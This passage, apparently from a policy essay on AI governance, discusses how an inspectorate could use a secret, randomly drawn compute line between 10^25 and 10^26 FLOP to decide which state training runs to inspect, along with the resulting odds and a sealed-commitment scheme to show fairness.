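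Keeping the threshold secret would require the most disclosure from states. A state can't report whether a run is above a threshold it doesn't know, so it would have to give the inspectorate an exact figure for every run that might be above it.

Secrecy is easier to defend when the hidden line affects only inspections. The parties could publish the limit and agree that, each year, the inspectorate will secretly draw a line between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP and inspect every run above it. If every point on a logarithmic scale were equally likely, the example run would have an 84% chance of inspection. Cutting the run to 6 × 10^25 FLOP would lower the chance only to 78%, so the state would have little reason to do it. Each state would know the rule and the odds in advance. The inspectorate could publish a sealed copy of the line at the start of the year and open it at the end, to prove that it had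 not moved the line to target anyone.
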